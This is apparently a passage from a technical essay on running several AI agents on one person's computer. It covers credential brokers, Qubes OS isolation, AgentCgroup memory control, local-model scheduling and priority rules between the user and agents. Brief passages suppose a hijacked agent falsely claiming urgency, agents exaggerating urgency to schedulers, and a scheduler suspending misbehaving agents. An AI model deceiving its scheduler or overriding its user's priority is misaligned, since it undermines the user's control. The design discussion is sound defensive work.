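These benefits depend on the broker being able to identify who made each request. On macOS and Linux, it can get the account a local program runs under from the kernel. But if several agents share Ana's account, the runtime has to give each agent its own token and stop the others from reading it.

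A broker protects the secret but doesn't prevent every misuse of the access it gives. A simple broker would still supply the right login to send the email with Ana's tax return. It is a good place to check recipients, though, because every message has to pass through it. Brokers are less useful for screen automation because a browser that is already logged in will accept an agent's clicks without a password.

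### Qubes OS

Qubes OS, whose first stable version came out in 2012, separates the user's activities by trust level and runs them in different virtual machines, called qubes. Ana could open strangers' mail in one, write code in another, do her banking in a third and keep her keys in a fourth that has no network connection. All their windows appear on one desktop, with coloured borders that show which qube each belongs to. A trusted part of the system draws the borders, so a program in the mail qube can't pass its window off as one from the banking qube.

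Each qube has its own files and clipboard. To move text between qubes, Ana copies it as usual, then presses extra keys to pass it to the other qube. To move a file, a program sends a request that a central policy can allow, refuse or refer to her. The mail agent's note would therefore stay in the mail qube unless she sent it to the coding qube or had written a policy that allowed the transfer. Qubes also has a credential broker called Split GPG, which keeps encryption keys in one qube and uses them to sign or decrypt messages for another.

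Keeping activities in separate virtual machines takes much more memory than running them as separate apps. Qubes runs well only on some computers, and programs that depend on fast graphics usually run worse on it. Users also have to decide where each activity belongs and keep to that decision when they are in a hurry. Someone who opens an attachment in the banking qube because that qube is already on the screen loses much of the benefit of the separation.

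Agents would make some of these decisions harder. An assistant that plans a trip may need Ana's mail, calendar and bank card, which she keeps in different qubes. If it can reach all of them, it reconnects what Qubes separated. If it has to ask her to approve every transfer, she may do much of the work herself. Qubes suits agents with one clear job, such as the coding agent, much better than a general assistant.

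### Memory, processor time and a local model

Even well-separated agents can slow or stop one another. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the resources a coding agent used during 144 runs of software tasks. The agent was Claude Code, using either Claude Haiku 4.5 on a server or GLM-4.7-Flash on the same machine as the agent. Average processor use was below 14% of one core, so many agents could have shared the processor, but memory was the bottleneck.

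The agent's own software needed about 185 MB, but running tests or installing packages could raise this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and in one case to about 4 GB. These peaks lasted only a second or two, and the highest was 15.4 times that run's average. A fixed memory limit set at the peak would waste most of the reserved memory, while one set at the average would stop the agent mid-test.

When a Linux machine runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process. *Ring-0 by Default* points out that the kernel chooses which process by rules for the whole machine and may stop an agent halfway through an action. On Ana's laptop, a large test started by the sub-agent could use up the memory. If the kernel then killed the assistant after it had paid for a train ticket but before it had recorded the payment, the assistant might buy a second ticket when it restarted.

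AgentCgroup sets resource limits for each command an agent runs, using control groups, a Linux feature that measures and restricts the resources a group of processes uses. If memory runs short, it slows low-priority agents and then freezes them, but tries not to kill them. An agent can flag in advance that a command will need a lot of memory. If the command fails anyway, the agent gets a message suggesting that it try something smaller.

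Zheng and colleagues tested this with recorded memory use from one high-priority session and two low-priority ones. Together the sessions needed about 1,233 MB, but the test allowed only 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, Linux killed one low-priority session. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority session took 2.8% longer. When memory was less scarce, the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority session's memory requests fell from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

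The result is promising but preliminary, because the experiment replayed recordings at 50 times their original speed, with no live agents, and needed a modified Linux kernel that Ana's laptop wouldn't have. The study was about cloud servers. On a laptop, her own apps would need a higher priority than any agent, or her word processor might freeze so that an agent's test could finish.

AgentCgroup controls only processor time and memory, so it wouldn't stop one agent from filling the queue of a model that runs on the laptop. If the coding agent submits a very long prompt, the assistant may have to wait for it. The model's software can also leak information between agents if it reuses work from earlier prompts, because an unusually fast reply may reveal that another agent recently sent similar text. The software should limit each agent's share of the model's time and avoid reusing work between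 agents at different trust levels. Sharma and Shah propose scheduling the model's time separately from the time for running tools, since an agent can use a lot of one and almost none of the other.

The agents and the person also share a limited battery. Microsoft listed a known problem in its preview that kept Windows from going to sleep while a Copilot conversation was active. Apple raised a related worry about Android phones on which several assistants listen for wake words at once.

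### Who should go first

When two actors try to make conflicting use of the same resource, something has to decide between them. In ordinary file systems, the outcome usually depends on timing, because the last program to save a file overwrites what was there.

Ana has the strongest claim, since every agent's authority comes from her. Windows and Android already let her take control of an agent's screen. On her own desktop, though, software that gives way to the user has to distinguish her input from an agent's, and an agent's simulated typing can look the same as hers. The operating system could solve this by giving priority only to input from the physical keyboard and mouse. Interrupting an agent when it has changed half of a file can also do damage, so it should normally finish or undo the current step before it gives way, but Ana also needs an emergency stop that works at once. STORM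 has no special rule for her, so if an agent saved the price list first, STORM would treat her edit as out of date like any other.

Giving priority to the person or agent that started first is predictable and lets them finish their work. Android's Computer Control allows only one session at a time. CoAgent fixes an order when the agents start and repairs their work to match it. But an agent may get stuck, or may reserve a file and then spend ten minutes reasoning, so reservations need an expiry time. BranchFS gives priority to whoever finishes first, which works if every branch has to pass the same tests, since otherwise sub-agents that skipped the tests would get priority.

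Agents can also negotiate. In a demonstration of *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that work for different people, two Claude agents needed to edit the same code, one to fix a security flaw and the other to tidy up. When asked separately, both put the security fix first. This is encouraging, but neither agent was hostile, and a hijacked agent would presumably claim that its work was urgent too. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for formal concurrency control, adds that negotiating in ordinary language uses up model time and nobody can audit rules that exist only inside a model. MPAC partly addresses this by recording the exchange in a fixed format. Negotiation could settle the order in which agents with equal rights act, but not what any of them is allowed to do.

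Trust levels are better for deciding whether an actor may do something than for deciding when it may do it. An agent that has read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to overwrite the file containing Ana's instructions, even if its request came first and nobody else wants the file. Qubes policies and the trust requirement for shared memory both work this way. But a high trust level is a poor reason to let an actor go first. Ana may trust her backup program completely and still want it to wait until her video call ends.

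Processor time, memory and access to a local model are easier to divide, because a scheduler can give each actor a share. AgentCgroup follows priorities set in advance. Sharma and Shah propose a scheduler that would also take into account budgets, deadlines, the risk of an action and signs that an agent is misbehaving, and could suspend an agent, but they give no measurements. A scheduler can't determine which of two edits is right, and if it relies on agents' own reports of urgency, every developer has a reason to make their agent exaggerate.

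These rules can also conflict. Suppose the mail agent has reserved Ana's calendar and the scheduler then freezes the agent because memory is short. The assistant now has to wait for the calendar, no matter how high its priority is. Operating systems have long handled this with priority inheritance, which temporarily gives the holder of a lock the priority of whichever process is waiting for it. If the agents' runtime manages the reservations itself, its developers have to build priority inheritance too, because the kernel has no record of what the frozen agent has reserved.
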